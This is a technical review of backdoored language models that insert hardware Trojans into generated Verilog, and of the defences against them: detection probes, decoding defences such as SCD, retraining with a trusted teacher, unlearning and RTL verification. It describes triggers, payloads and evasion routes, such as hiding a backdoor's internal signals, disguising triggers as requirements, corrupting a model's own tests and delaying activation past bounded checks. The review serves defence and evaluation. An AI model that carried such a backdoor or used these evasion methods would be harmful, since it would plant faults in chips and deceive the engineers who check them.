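The researchers included a few groups of prompts in the test pool because those groups were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. That may be true for a trigger such as Harry Potter, but a general collection is unlikely to contain prompts close to a signal name such as "writefifo", so a design house would have to build the pool from its own specifications and RTL.

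Attackers can try to defeat this comparison by training the backdoored model to keep its internal signals close to those of the clean one. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this, they couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues trained similar "ghost" models. Backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests had an average success rate of 9% instead of 39%, but in the three smaller models, backdoors that changed the tone still worked 68% of the time. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether Haselhorst's method would detect those, so it isn't clear that an attacker has to weaken a backdoor to hide it.

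### Watching the model while it works

If a tester can't find the trigger in advance, a monitor might notice it when somebody uses it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals. To build one, a researcher can record the average signal for two contrasting sets of prompts and use the difference between them as a direction:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{h}_{\text{good}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

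*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which such probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes used general contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

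The models in those experiments were built for research. A probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger is present, so it adds little to a test before purchase unless the test prompts include the trigger. It is more useful in daily work, where engineers supply thousands of real prompts.

A good detector also doesn't show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' internal signals down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language.

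ConfGuard, a 2025 detector cited in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, monitors the model's output instead. As a model writes, it gives each token a probability. ConfGuard's developers noticed that a backdoored model gives the tokens of its payload unusually high and steady probabilities. The detector tracks these probabilities over a short run of tokens and raises an alarm when they stay too high for too long. Its developers report that it caught nearly all payloads with few false alarms and almost no delay.

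Verilog may be a difficult case for this method. Port lists and reset blocks are so standard that a clean model also predicts them with high confidence, which could cause false alarms. The hidden copy that Yang and colleagues used might be easy to detect because its two lines are nearly the same in every circuit. A Trojan that the model adapts to the surrounding logic would probably be less predictable and could go undetected.

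### What an alarm is worth

Detectors also raise alarms about clean models. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019, tested detectors on a large scale. The standards institute NIST trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models. The programme's final report describes two main families of detectors, which analyse a model's weights or reconstruct its trigger. It also describes "natural Trojans", inputs that act like triggers in clean models although nobody planted them. A detector can therefore flag a model because of a real weakness when there has been no attack.

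NIST typically put a backdoor in about half of the models in a test set. In a public repository the share is presumably far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean models. The probability that a model with an alarm really has a backdoor is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4.3\%$$

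Out of 100,000 models, the scanner would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998. If the false-alarm rate were 21%, the highest rate compatible with Microsoft's test on 13 clean models, only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

For a design house, an alarm that is right 4% of the time can still be useful, because a backdoor would cost far more than switching to another checkpoint. If the company wants to keep the model, it can run a second, equally accurate scanner. If the two scanners made mistakes independently, a second alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor to about 67%. In practice, a natural Trojan could cause both to raise a false alarm.

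Assuming the scanner detects 90% of the backdoors that real attackers use, a passed scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But every detection rate in this field comes from backdoors that researchers made themselves.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In one of their constructions, the attacker gives a classifier an extra component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

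A backdoor can be designed to activate only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only someone with the private key can produce. Finding a triggering input without the key would therefore amount to forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no realistic number of queries will reveal an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the clean one. This guarantee assumes that the tester can only send queries, and a tester with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

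Another kind of backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which one layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker, who must control the random numbers used in training, draws this layer from a special distribution that looks like the normal one. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that such a backdoor can be hidden in large language models trained in the usual way.

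Scanners succeed in experiments partly because most of the backdoors tested were not designed to evade detection. The theory shows that some backdoors can evade even better scanners, at least when testers only have query access. But a signature is a long string of seemingly random characters that no engineer would type by accident, so the attacker would have to place it in something the model reads, such as a datasheet or the comments in a purchased circuit block. Controlling those inputs can help protect against backdoors that testing misses. The payload also still has to appear in the RTL, where engineers can look for it without knowing anything about the trigger.

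## Suppressing a backdoor without finding it

A design house that can't rule out a backdoor can still try to stop it from working. It can clean up the prompt before the model reads it, interfere with the model's choice of tokens, or retrain the model. None of these methods requires knowing the trigger, but without the trigger the design house can't easily check whether they worked.

### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

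The approach that takes the least computation is to remove the trigger from the prompt. A filter called ONION uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to find and delete the words that fit worst with the rest of the text. This works best when the trigger looks odd. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ONION on three backdoored models that classified film reviews. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 16–22% when the trigger was the meaningless string "mn", but the rate stayed at 81–93% when the trigger was an ordinary sentence about watching a 3D film.

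Hardware specifications contain many words, such as signal names, to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. When Yang and colleagues used ONION to delete five tokens from each VerilogEval prompt, their backdoored Verilog models scored 2 to 6 points lower on Pass@1 than clean models, and the attack success rate was still 60%.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts, by translating them into Chinese and back or by paraphrasing them. The "security" trigger often survived as a related word because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Also, a company that runs a local model to keep its specifications private gains little if it first sends them to GPT-5.

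### How Semantic Consensus Decoding works

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD), a defence that keeps the original prompt but compares it with a shorter one. They assume that attackers hide triggers in non-functional wording, such as "clean" or "efficient", which doesn't change what the circuit has to do.

A small model, the extractor, reduces the prompt to its functional requirements. The code model then scores every token in its vocabulary twice, once for the full prompt ($\ell_{\text{full}}$) and once for the reduced prompt ($\ell_{\text{key}}$). SCD picks the next token from the fused scores

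$$\ell_{\text{SCD}} = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} (\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores. The setting $\beta$, normally 1.5, controls how quickly SCD stops trusting the full prompt as the difference grows.

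Take one of the paper's examples, "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean", and suppose that "security" is the trigger. The extractor shortens the request to "8-bit synchronous counter". The model reads both versions, each with the same module header, which names the module and its inputs and outputs. At some point the backdoor pushes the model towards the first token of the payload. Suppose this token scores 12 with the full prompt and 4 with the short one, the token that a clean model would write scores 9 and 10, and $D$ is 2. The weight $e^{-\beta D}$ is then $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, and the fused scores are

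$$4 + 0.05 \times (12 - 4) = 4.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 + 0.05 \times (9 - 10) \approx 10$$

so the model writes the clean token. If the extra wording were harmless, $D$ might be only 0.1. The weight would then be 0.86, and the full prompt would keep most of its influence.

To train the extractor, two Verilog engineers shortened 100 specifications by hand. GPT-4o shortened thousands more by following their examples, and GPT-5 removed the poor results. The engineers later rated 100 of the extractor's outputs and found 80 complete, 17 with small errors and 3 missing important requirements.

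### What SCD achieved

Yang and colleagues tested SCD on their poisoned versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They gave each model three separate backdoors, with the triggers "cf" (inserted three times), "Make sure the code is correct" and "security". The table shows averages over the nine combinations:

| Defence | ASR on VerilogEval v2 | ASR on ResBench | Pass@1 on VerilogEval v2 |
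|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 93% | 41% |
| ONION, five tokens deleted | 60% | 12% | 35% |
| Translation and back | 69% | 48% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 24% | 13% | 40% |
| SCD | 2.16% | 1.39% | 44% |

The reduction is large, and SCD also worked with 1% to 10% of the data poisoned and with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It adds a modest amount of computation because the code model has to process two prompts, but the model still wrote 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card.

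The 1.39% average on ResBench needs correcting because it includes CodeLlama results that match the paper's figures for a stronger setting, $\beta = 2.5$. At the default setting, the average is about 2.6%. SCD seems to raise CodeLlama's Pass@1 on VerilogEval to 44%, from 35% for a clean model. But CodeLlama's percentages can't come from the benchmark's 156 tasks. They fit 132 tasks for one trigger and 84 for the other two, so the gain may only mean that the missing tasks were harder. For the other two models, Pass@1 rose by 0.2 and 3 points, which could be chance.

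All the Pass@1 figures for SCD come from prompts that contained a trigger. The paper doesn't show how much SCD affects the ordinary requests that make up nearly all of an engineer's work.

The fusion step may matter less than the extractor. At $\beta = 3$, where the full prompt has the least influence, Pass@1 on VerilogEval was still about 43%. These results suggest that discarding non-functional wording would lower the quality of the code only slightly, although Yang and colleagues say that it would hurt the code. A design house could get much of the benefit by having its engineers write prompts that contain only functional requirements.

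### Triggers that SCD would miss

SCD can't suppress a trigger that appears in both prompts. Yang and colleagues assume the module header is clean, because an attacker who changed it would break the testbench. But RTL-Breaker used a module name and a signal name as triggers, and an engineer using the model could choose either one without the attacker changing anything. Its falling-clock-edge trigger is a functional requirement, so a good extractor has to keep it.

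The evidence for the main assumption is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues take the stable Pass@1 of their poisoned models as a sign that the triggers were non-functional. But the payload copies an input to an unused signal, so the circuit would pass its tests wherever the trigger was.

They acknowledge that an attacker could disguise a trigger as a requirement, for example by asking the circuit to handle the input 0xDEAD as a special case. In their section on such adaptive attacks, they don't test one, but they do test an extreme defence in which the reduced prompt contains only the module header. At $\beta = 1.5$, this brought the ASR to zero but cut Qwen2.5-Coder's Pass@1 from 46% to 17%, because an adder and a multiplier can have the same inputs and outputs. *Lethe* (2025) and *Plato's Form* (2026), which both repair a model's weights, report ASRs of roughly 9% to 11% against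 attackers who knew about the defence, although on text classification rather than Verilog.

The extractor's results may also be inflated, because all three test triggers appear in the paper's examples of wording to remove. If the training data also contained those triggers, the extractor was tested on words it had been trained to delete.

SCD was tested against only one payload, the same two lines in every circuit, and the ASR counts only those lines. Results for CleanGen, an earlier defence, suggest that the type of payload matters. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a trusted model (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), it removed a fixed payload completely but left an ASR of about 70% when the payload was a wrong answer to the user's question. A Trojan that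 fits into the surrounding logic is more like the wrong answer than the fixed text. SCD works differently from CleanGen, so it might do better against such a Trojan, but nobody has tested this.

A company also needs the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary, which it can get from a model on its own machines but usually not from a hosted assistant. The extractor is another third-party component, a version of Alibaba's Qwen further trained on labels that GPT-4o wrote. If the extractor had a backdoor, it could leave a trigger in the prompt or add one, though its output is a short text that an engineer can read.

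### Why the claimed limit doesn't hold

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that no trigger can overpower SCD, provided that it is in the non-functional wording. They call the trigger's effect on the scores $\Delta$ and assume that $D$ is about equal to it. The part of the effect that gets through is then $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{\beta e} \approx 0.25 \quad \text{for } \beta = 1.5$$

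A stronger trigger would raise $D$ and so weaken its own influence.

The problem is that $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the trigger raises only $k$ of the $V$ scores by $\Delta$ and leaves the others alone. Then

$$D = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{k}{V}}, \qquad \text{and the limit becomes} \qquad \frac{1}{\beta e}\sqrt{\frac{V}{k}}$$

With 32,000 tokens and $k = 10$, the limit is about 14 instead of 0.25. Adding 14 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about a million, so a limit this high offers no protection. In the counter example, if only the payload token's score had changed, from 4 to 12, $D$ would have been 0.04 and the fused score 11.5, so the model would have written the payload.

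SCD still worked in the experiments, presumably because the triggers and the other deleted words changed many scores at once. The size of the change seems to depend on the model. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ASR on VerilogEval was 0% for DeepSeek-Coder and 88% for CodeLlama. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the change for a new model, so setting $\beta$ to 2.5 or 3 is safer than using the default. In these tests, doing so lowered Pass@1 by at most about two points.

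*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For instance, if the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$, the user can pick a random $r$, query the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model then never receives $x$, which might contain the trigger. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the relation between a written specification and its Verilog.

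### Retraining with a trusted teacher

RTLGuard, which Rezakhani and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to repair the model itself. They fine-tuned a "teacher", a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, on 5,000 specifications with matching RTL that they treated as clean. They then added an adapter to the suspect model, the "student", and trained only the adapter, along with a matrix $W$ that converts the teacher's internal signals to the student's format. The training minimises

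$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{KD}} + 0.03\,L_{\text{FA}}$$

- $L_{\text{CE}}$, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, is low when the student gives high probability to the clean RTL.
- $L_{\text{KD}}$ is low when the student's probabilities for each next token match the teacher's. With scores $z^T$ and $z^S$ for teacher and student, and $\tau = 2$ to soften the probabilities, it is the average over the RTL tokens of $\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z^T/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z^S/\tau)\big)$, where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
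- $L_{\text{FA}}$ is low when the internal signals in the last layer match. It is the average of $\lVert h^S - W h^T \rVert^2$.

After one pass through the clean data, the company discards the teacher and keeps the repaired student. The table gives the main results, which use LoRA, a common kind of adapter. For each student it shows the teacher that worked best, with the teacher's size in brackets:

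| Student | Original Pass@1 | Poisoned Pass@1 | Poisoned ASR | Repaired Pass@1 | Repaired ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (7B) | 32.05% | 19.23% | 91% | 45.51% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (3B) | 41.67% | 17.94% | 94% | 43.58% | 18% |
| CodeLlama-13B (3B) | 35.89% | 21.15% | 93% | 40.38% | 18% |
| CodeV-R1 (3B) | 57.05% | 29.48% | 68% | 31.41% | 16% |

The type of adapter also affects the result. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 9% and a Pass@1 of 47.43%, the best result in the paper.

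Three of the repaired models in the table score higher than the originals, probably because these general-purpose models learned more Verilog from the clean data. CodeV-R1 was already a Verilog specialist, and the repair restored very little of what it had lost. The repaired model scored slightly below an untouched Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. This is the least encouraging result for a design house, which would most want to save its specialised checkpoints.

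Much of the effect came from the clean data alone. Fine-tuning without a teacher lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ASR to 30%, with a Pass@1 of 31%. Matching the teacher's probabilities lowered the ASR to 19%, and matching its internal signals lowered it to 16%.

Rezakhani and colleagues also adapted two earlier repair methods. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which also uses a teacher, left an ASR of 24% and a Pass@1 of 44%. Selective Amnesia, which makes the model forget and then relearn its task, left an ASR of 22% and a Pass@1 of 29%. The LoRA version of RTLGuard left a lower ASR than NAD, 16% against 24%, but each ASR comes from only 100 prompts. The standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so the improvement over NAD is not clear. The LoRA version's advantage over Selective Amnesia in Pass@1 is more convincing.

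The researchers used a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to judge which circuits contained Trojans. As a check, they had a DeepSeek model label the outputs of the repaired 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it produced the same ASR, 12%. That figure matches the result for a second test set, drawn from RTL++, rather than the 16% in the main results, which used OriGen. Two judges can also produce the same total while labelling individual circuits differently. The researchers inspected some of the outputs by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. They don't report how often the judge flags Trojans in an unpoisoned model's output, so some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms.

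The "trusted" teacher could also have a backdoor. It was a downloaded Qwen model, and its small size doesn't make its pretraining any easier to check. If Qwen2.5-Coder had a backdoor from pretraining, the teacher and a Qwen student might both have it, and matching one to the other would not remove it. The clean data is also open to some doubt because it came from OriGen, which draws on GitHub code.

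### Repairing a habit or a backdoor

The larger doubt is that RTLGuard may have repaired a general habit of writing Trojans rather than a narrow backdoor. Its poisoned models had no known trigger in the prompt and probably wrote Trojans for most requests. Clean fine-tuning can correct such a habit directly, because every clean example shows the model what it should have written. It corrects a narrow backdoor much less reliably, because the clean prompts don't contain the trigger and the model never has to change its response to it. Safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* under similar conditions.

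In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same three losses as RTLGuard on models with known triggers. In their main test on film reviews, fine-tuning an adapter on clean data left an ASR of 83–100% for the word and sentence triggers. The equivalent step in RTLGuard left 30%. This strongly suggests that the RTLGuard models didn't have a backdoor of the usual kind, although the tasks and models also differed.

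The full method cut the ASR of Zhao and colleagues' word and sentence triggers to 2–11%, so a teacher can help against a real trigger. Most of the reduction came from matching the teacher's internal signals. For the sentence trigger in Llama 3, the ASR was 84% after matching only the teacher's probabilities and 5% after matching only its internal signals. In RTLGuard, matching the signals changed the result by just three points. The method was also less reliable on a harder task, sorting news articles into four topics, where up to 47% of the attacks still worked when the trigger was a type of sentence structure.

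Given these results, RTLGuard could plausibly weaken a real backdoor in a Verilog model. This would be simple to test, since Yang and colleagues have published models with known triggers.

### Unlearning and pruning

Unlearning trains a model to forget particular material, so the company has to know what that material is. *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on Verilog that included 835 designs with an RTL-Breaker payload, then tried six unlearning methods. Before unlearning, by a standard measure of overlap, the model's answers reproduced 94.3% of the text of the malicious designs. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make that text less likely, cut this to 2.8%. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals for the unwanted designs and preserves them for others, cut it to 8.5%.

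Gradient ascent can also destroy a model. In another of their experiments, where the models had to forget leaked benchmark problems, three rounds of gradient ascent reduced Pass@1 on VerilogEval from 43% to zero, while RMU left it at 35%. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (2025) therefore proposes an unlearning method that tries to protect Verilog syntax while removing memorised designs, leaked benchmarks and unsafe coding patterns. Wang and colleagues measured how much text the model still reproduced, which doesn't show whether a trigger still worked.

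A buyer rarely has the malicious designs, but the model's developer might, for example after someone reports poisoned files in a public dataset. A developer that knows which files are bad can also delete them and fine-tune the base model again, which removes the cause of the backdoor and costs little for a small model.

Pruning disables the parts of a network that seem responsible for the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for inputs that act like a trigger, then disables the 0.1% of neurons most closely linked to them. In six open-weight models, this cut the ASR by more than 95% and preserved about 97% of normal performance. The payload in those tests was compliance with harmful requests, so a design house would need another way to recognise a trigger's effect to use the method on RTL.

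### When to discard the model

Discarding a downloaded checkpoint that has shown signs of a backdoor is usually better than repairing it. To use RTLGuard, a company needs a clean base model and several thousand clean pairs of specifications and RTL. Once it has fine-tuned the teacher, it already has a Verilog model with a better-known history than the checkpoint. In the best RTLGuard result, the teacher was as large as the student. Rezakhani and colleagues don't report the teacher's Pass@1, so we don't know what the company would gain by repairing the student instead of using the teacher.

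The remaining risk is also high. If each triggered request has a 16% chance of producing a Trojan, the chance of at least one in ten such requests is

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 83\%$$

At the 9% that remained with DoRA, it is about 61%, and at SCD's 2.16% it is still about 20%.

The company also cannot confirm a repair by planting a test backdoor and checking that it is gone afterward. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried this kind of repair on models that retrieve documents for a search system. The retraining completely removed the planted backdoor but left the original in place.

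Repair makes more sense for a model the company doesn't want to lose, such as its own model trained on years of internal designs. If the company later finds a few poisoned files among those designs, it can retrain the model without them or, if that is too expensive, try to unlearn them. SCD is more useful as a precaution, for a local model that has passed every test and that the company intends to use anyway. It doesn't change the weights, so engineers who suspect that it has removed something they asked for can turn it off and compare the circuits generated with and without it.

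## Checking the hardware code a model produces

A design house should treat a model's RTL like a circuit block from an unknown supplier, whatever precautions it has taken with the model. Tests that come with the RTL may help explain it, but they are not evidence that it is safe. Most of the checks below are already part of normal verification. They require different inputs from the engineer, and one check may easily catch a Trojan that another misses.

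| Method | What it needs | What a clean result shows | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A testbench that knows the right answers | The circuit was right for the inputs tried | Conditions the test never created |
| Coverage | A record of the code each simulation exercised | The tests reached the code | Wrong results that nobody compared with the right ones |
| Assertions | Written rules about signals | No test broke a rule | Faults that break no written rule |
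| Formal property checking | Assertions and computing time | The rule holds for every input, sometimes only for a limited number of clock cycles | Missing rules and, in a limited check, Trojans that activate later |
| Equivalence checking | A trusted second design | Both designs give the same outputs | Faults that are in both designs |
| Information-flow tracking | A list of secrets and where each may go | The secret can't reach a forbidden place | Damage that involves no secret, and leaks through physical effects |
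| Searches for rarely used logic | The RTL or netlist, and for some methods the tests | No part of the circuit looks unusually idle | Trojans built from parts that each look normal |

All seven also assume that nobody has tampered with the verification tools.

### A wrong value at one address

One of RTL-Breaker's payloads is a memory with 256 addresses. It works normally except at the last address, 255, where every read returns the hexadecimal value FFFD instead of the stored data. A thousand random reads have about a 98% chance of including that address, the same as for the 8-bit value in RTL-Breaker's FIFO fault.

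The testbench must then detect that the value is wrong, so it has to record what it writes to each address and compare every read with that record. A testbench that only checks whether the memory responds will never catch the fault. If the test also picks its write addresses at random, and makes 1,000 writes before the 1,000 reads, address 255 may never receive a value to compare, and the chance of catching the fault is about 96%.

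A directed test, in which the engineer chooses the inputs, is more reliable and takes less work. It writes a different value to each of the 256 addresses and then reads them all back. This takes 512 operations and is certain to expose the fault.

### Conditions too rare for random tests

Now suppose that the circuit condition is a single value on a 32-bit bus. The chance that a billion random cycles include it is

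$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-32}\right)^{10^9} \approx 21\%$$

A 95% chance of activating the Trojan with random inputs would take about 13 billion cycles, or 15 days on a simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second. Published Trojans can be far harder to activate. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) cites activation probabilities as low as 6.4 × 10⁻²³. If that is the probability per clock cycle, even a finished chip running at 1 GHz would need about 1.5 million years of random inputs for the same chance.

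A directed test can't try every value of a 32-bit bus, so the engineer has to know which ones matter. Some, such as zero and the highest address, come from the specification. The specification won't contain the value an attacker chose as a trigger, but the RTL often will. A script can easily collect every constant that the RTL compares with a signal and feed those values into the simulation.

Coverage reports can also help reveal a payload. If the payload sits in its own branch of the code and no test has created the circuit condition that triggers it, the report lists the branch as never executed. An engineer who inspects that branch finds a comparison that the specification doesn't explain. This works only if the team investigates such gaps instead of waiving them at the end of a late project.

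Language models can also raise test coverage. In their May 2026 review, Knechtel and colleagues describe an agent that reads coverage reports and adds tests until they exercise nearly all the transitions of complex state machines (circuits that move between a fixed set of states). But a Trojan that depends on a data value may add no state or transition, so the tests can miss it even with coverage near 100%.

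### Searching for logic that is rarely used

Some tools look for Trojans by their inactivity. UCI marks logic that had no effect on the results during testing. FANCI needs no tests, because it estimates how often each input of a piece of logic can change its output. For a comparison of $n$ bits with a constant, one bit matters only when all the others match, which happens for a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

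of their values. That is 1 in 128 for the memory's 8-bit address and about 1 in 2 billion for a 32-bit value, so the second comparison stands out clearly.

An attacker who knows the method can avoid such extreme values. If the circuit checks four bits at a time over several clock cycles, the fraction for each step is 1 in 8, which is typical of ordinary logic. Faruque and colleagues note that a 2014 study, DeTrust, got Trojans past both FANCI and a similar tool, VeriTrust, and that an engineer still has to review what these tools flag. Error handlers and test modes are also rarely active, so the tools can flag harmless logic.

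A Trojan can also hide in behavior that the specification leaves undefined. A state machine with five states needs three bits, which can represent eight states, and the designer may not care what happens in the other three. Tests based on the specification can't check those three because it defines no correct behavior for them. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) presents a method for finding Trojans that use such gaps. An engineer can close many of these gaps by requiring every unused state to lead back to reset.

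### Proofs and their limits

Formal property checking doesn't depend on luck. For the memory, an engineer would write one assertion:

$$\text{for every address } a: \quad \text{the last value written to } a \text{ was } d \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a read from } a \text{ returns } d$$

The tool treats $a$ as an unknown and searches for a value that breaks the rule. It finds 255 and prints the writes and reads that show the fault. A comparison with a 32-bit constant needn't be much harder, because the tool derives the constant from the logic instead of guessing.

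A complete proof is often infeasible for a large design because the number of possible states grows too fast. Engineers then use bounded model checking, which covers every input but only for a certain number of clock cycles after a starting point. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) shows the risk of this limit with a Trojan in an AES encryption circuit. A Cadence tool easily found the original version and showed its circuit condition. The researchers then changed the Trojan to activate after the last cycle the tool could check, which increased the circuit's area by only 0.4%. A 32-bit counter could create such a delay. At 1 GHz it runs through all its values in 4.3 seconds, but a check that starts at reset would have to follow it for 4.3 billion cycles.

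*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) describes a way to check for Trojans without a trusted design for comparison. It applies to accelerators in which earlier tasks don't affect the results of later ones. Two copies of such an accelerator with different histories should give the same answer to the same input, but the answers can differ if a Trojan in one copy has been counting towards activation. The method covers activation sequences of any length. It can't check the memory, whose output is supposed to depend on earlier writes, and it would miss a fault that produces the same wrong answer in both copies.

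Information-flow tracking traces where data can go. The engineer labels a secret, such as an encryption key, and the tool follows everything that depends on it. If the key can influence a debug port, the tool reports the path, even if it opens only under a rare condition. The engineer has to allow legitimate paths, since encrypted output also depends on the key. The same technique can check whether untrusted data can corrupt important values, such as the address of a processor's next instruction. The technique would miss the fault in the memory unless somebody had labelled the stored data, and the assertion above is a simpler way to find it.

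### The missing reference

Equivalence checking proves that two designs give the same outputs for every input. Design teams normally use it to compare their RTL with the netlist that the synthesis software made from it. If the RTL contains the Trojan's faulty memory, so does the netlist, and the check passes because the two designs match.

To expose the Trojan, the company needs a second design that it trusts. Mankali and colleagues point out that designers often supply a reference model for normal verification. A reference model for a memory takes only a few lines of code. The company may also have an earlier version of the block or a software model written by the chip's architects. But if it is asking a language model for RTL because no design exists yet, the only description is a specification in ordinary language, which an equivalence checker can't use.

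The company can create a reference by having an engineer, or a model from another developer, write the circuit a second time. A Trojan that is in only one version will then show up as a difference, but so will harmless design choices. If the specification doesn't say what an empty FIFO should output, for example, two correct versions may behave differently, and someone has to decide whether each difference is harmless. Writing everything twice would also take up much of the time saved by using a model, so this makes most sense for small blocks that protect keys, memory access or debug ports.

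Asking the same model twice takes fewer resources but is a much weaker check. VeriThoughts, a system in the May 2026 review, uses formal verification to check its model's answers for consistency. This can remove random mistakes, but it would miss a backdoor that puts the same Trojan into every version.

### Why one model should not write the design and its tests

One model might write the memory, the testbench and the assertions, all from prompts based on the same specification. If that specification contains the model's trigger, the backdoor could affect all three. The testbench might stop at address 254, for example, which would look like an ordinary mistake. None of the hardware-code experiments described earlier tested a backdoor that also corrupts the tests, but an attacker would only need to add corrupted tests to the poisoned examples.

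The model's tests can miss a Trojan even if they have no backdoor. If the model derives the assertions from the finished RTL, they may describe what the circuit does instead of what it should do. One assertion could then require a read from address 255 to return FFFD, and the formal tool would prove it.

Accidental errors are a more common reason to separate writing the code from testing it. Suppose a model and a separate tester each misread 5% of requirements. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same requirement 0.25% of the time. If one model writes both the code and the tests and keeps its first reading, the figure can be as high as 5%, or 20 times as much. Knechtel and colleagues report that turning off randomness in a model's answers makes its assertions more reliable, although linking a requirement to the right signals remains difficult. Turning off randomness also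 makes the model more likely to repeat a misreading.

An engineer should use the specification to write the most important assertions before seeing the RTL. A model from another developer can write the remaining assertions and the testbench, also without seeing the RTL. The agent that writes the RTL should not have permission to edit the assertions or the testbench.

### Faults that functional tests don't show

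RTL-Breaker's slow adder gives correct sums, so every method that compares outputs will accept it. Timing analysis can catch it by adding up the delays along each path through the circuit. If each bit adds 0.02 nanoseconds, a 64-bit version takes 1.28 nanoseconds and fails in a chip with a 1-nanosecond clock. A 4-bit version takes only 0.08 nanoseconds, so it will probably go unnoticed and cause no harm.

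A target for the whole chip reveals a slow block only if that block limits the chip's speed. Setting delay, power and area budgets for each block before the model writes any RTL reveals the problem earlier. For an adder, the engineer can get a fair budget by writing $a + b$ and letting the synthesis software choose the circuit. A coding rule could also require this form for all ordinary arithmetic unless there is a reason to build the circuit by hand.

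Budgets are less useful against Trojans, which can be tiny. The altered AES Trojan's 0.4% would fall within the normal margin for area, and so would the hidden copy of a module's input that Yang and colleagues used as a payload. They call it a covert register, but as printed it has no clock and is one bit wide. Synthesis would reduce it to a wire that carries one bit of the input and stores nothing.

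Two simple rules catch this payload. The first forbids attributes such as `keep`, which tell the synthesis software not to remove a signal, unless an engineer has approved each use. It should also cover instructions that make synthesis skip part of the code, because the simulator may then test a different circuit from the one the factory makes. The second rule is a standard lint check for signals that nothing reads. An attacker could get past this check by connecting the copy to something that looks useful, so an engineer still has to find out why the signal exists.

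### Language models and classifiers that look for Trojans

Researchers have also trained or prompted models to find Trojans directly in the code. This needs no testbench, assertions or reference, and it takes seconds. The results look excellent only if false alarms are ignored.

Faruque and colleagues gave three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, descriptions of typical Trojans and asked them to examine 14 infected designs based on a memory controller, a serial port and an AES circuit. All three models found all 14 Trojans, but Llama also reported four that didn't exist. The researchers then had a language model rename variables, add redundant logic and restructure the code without changing what the circuits did. Gemini still found all 14 Trojans, while GPT-4o and Llama each found 12, and Llama's false reports rose to six.

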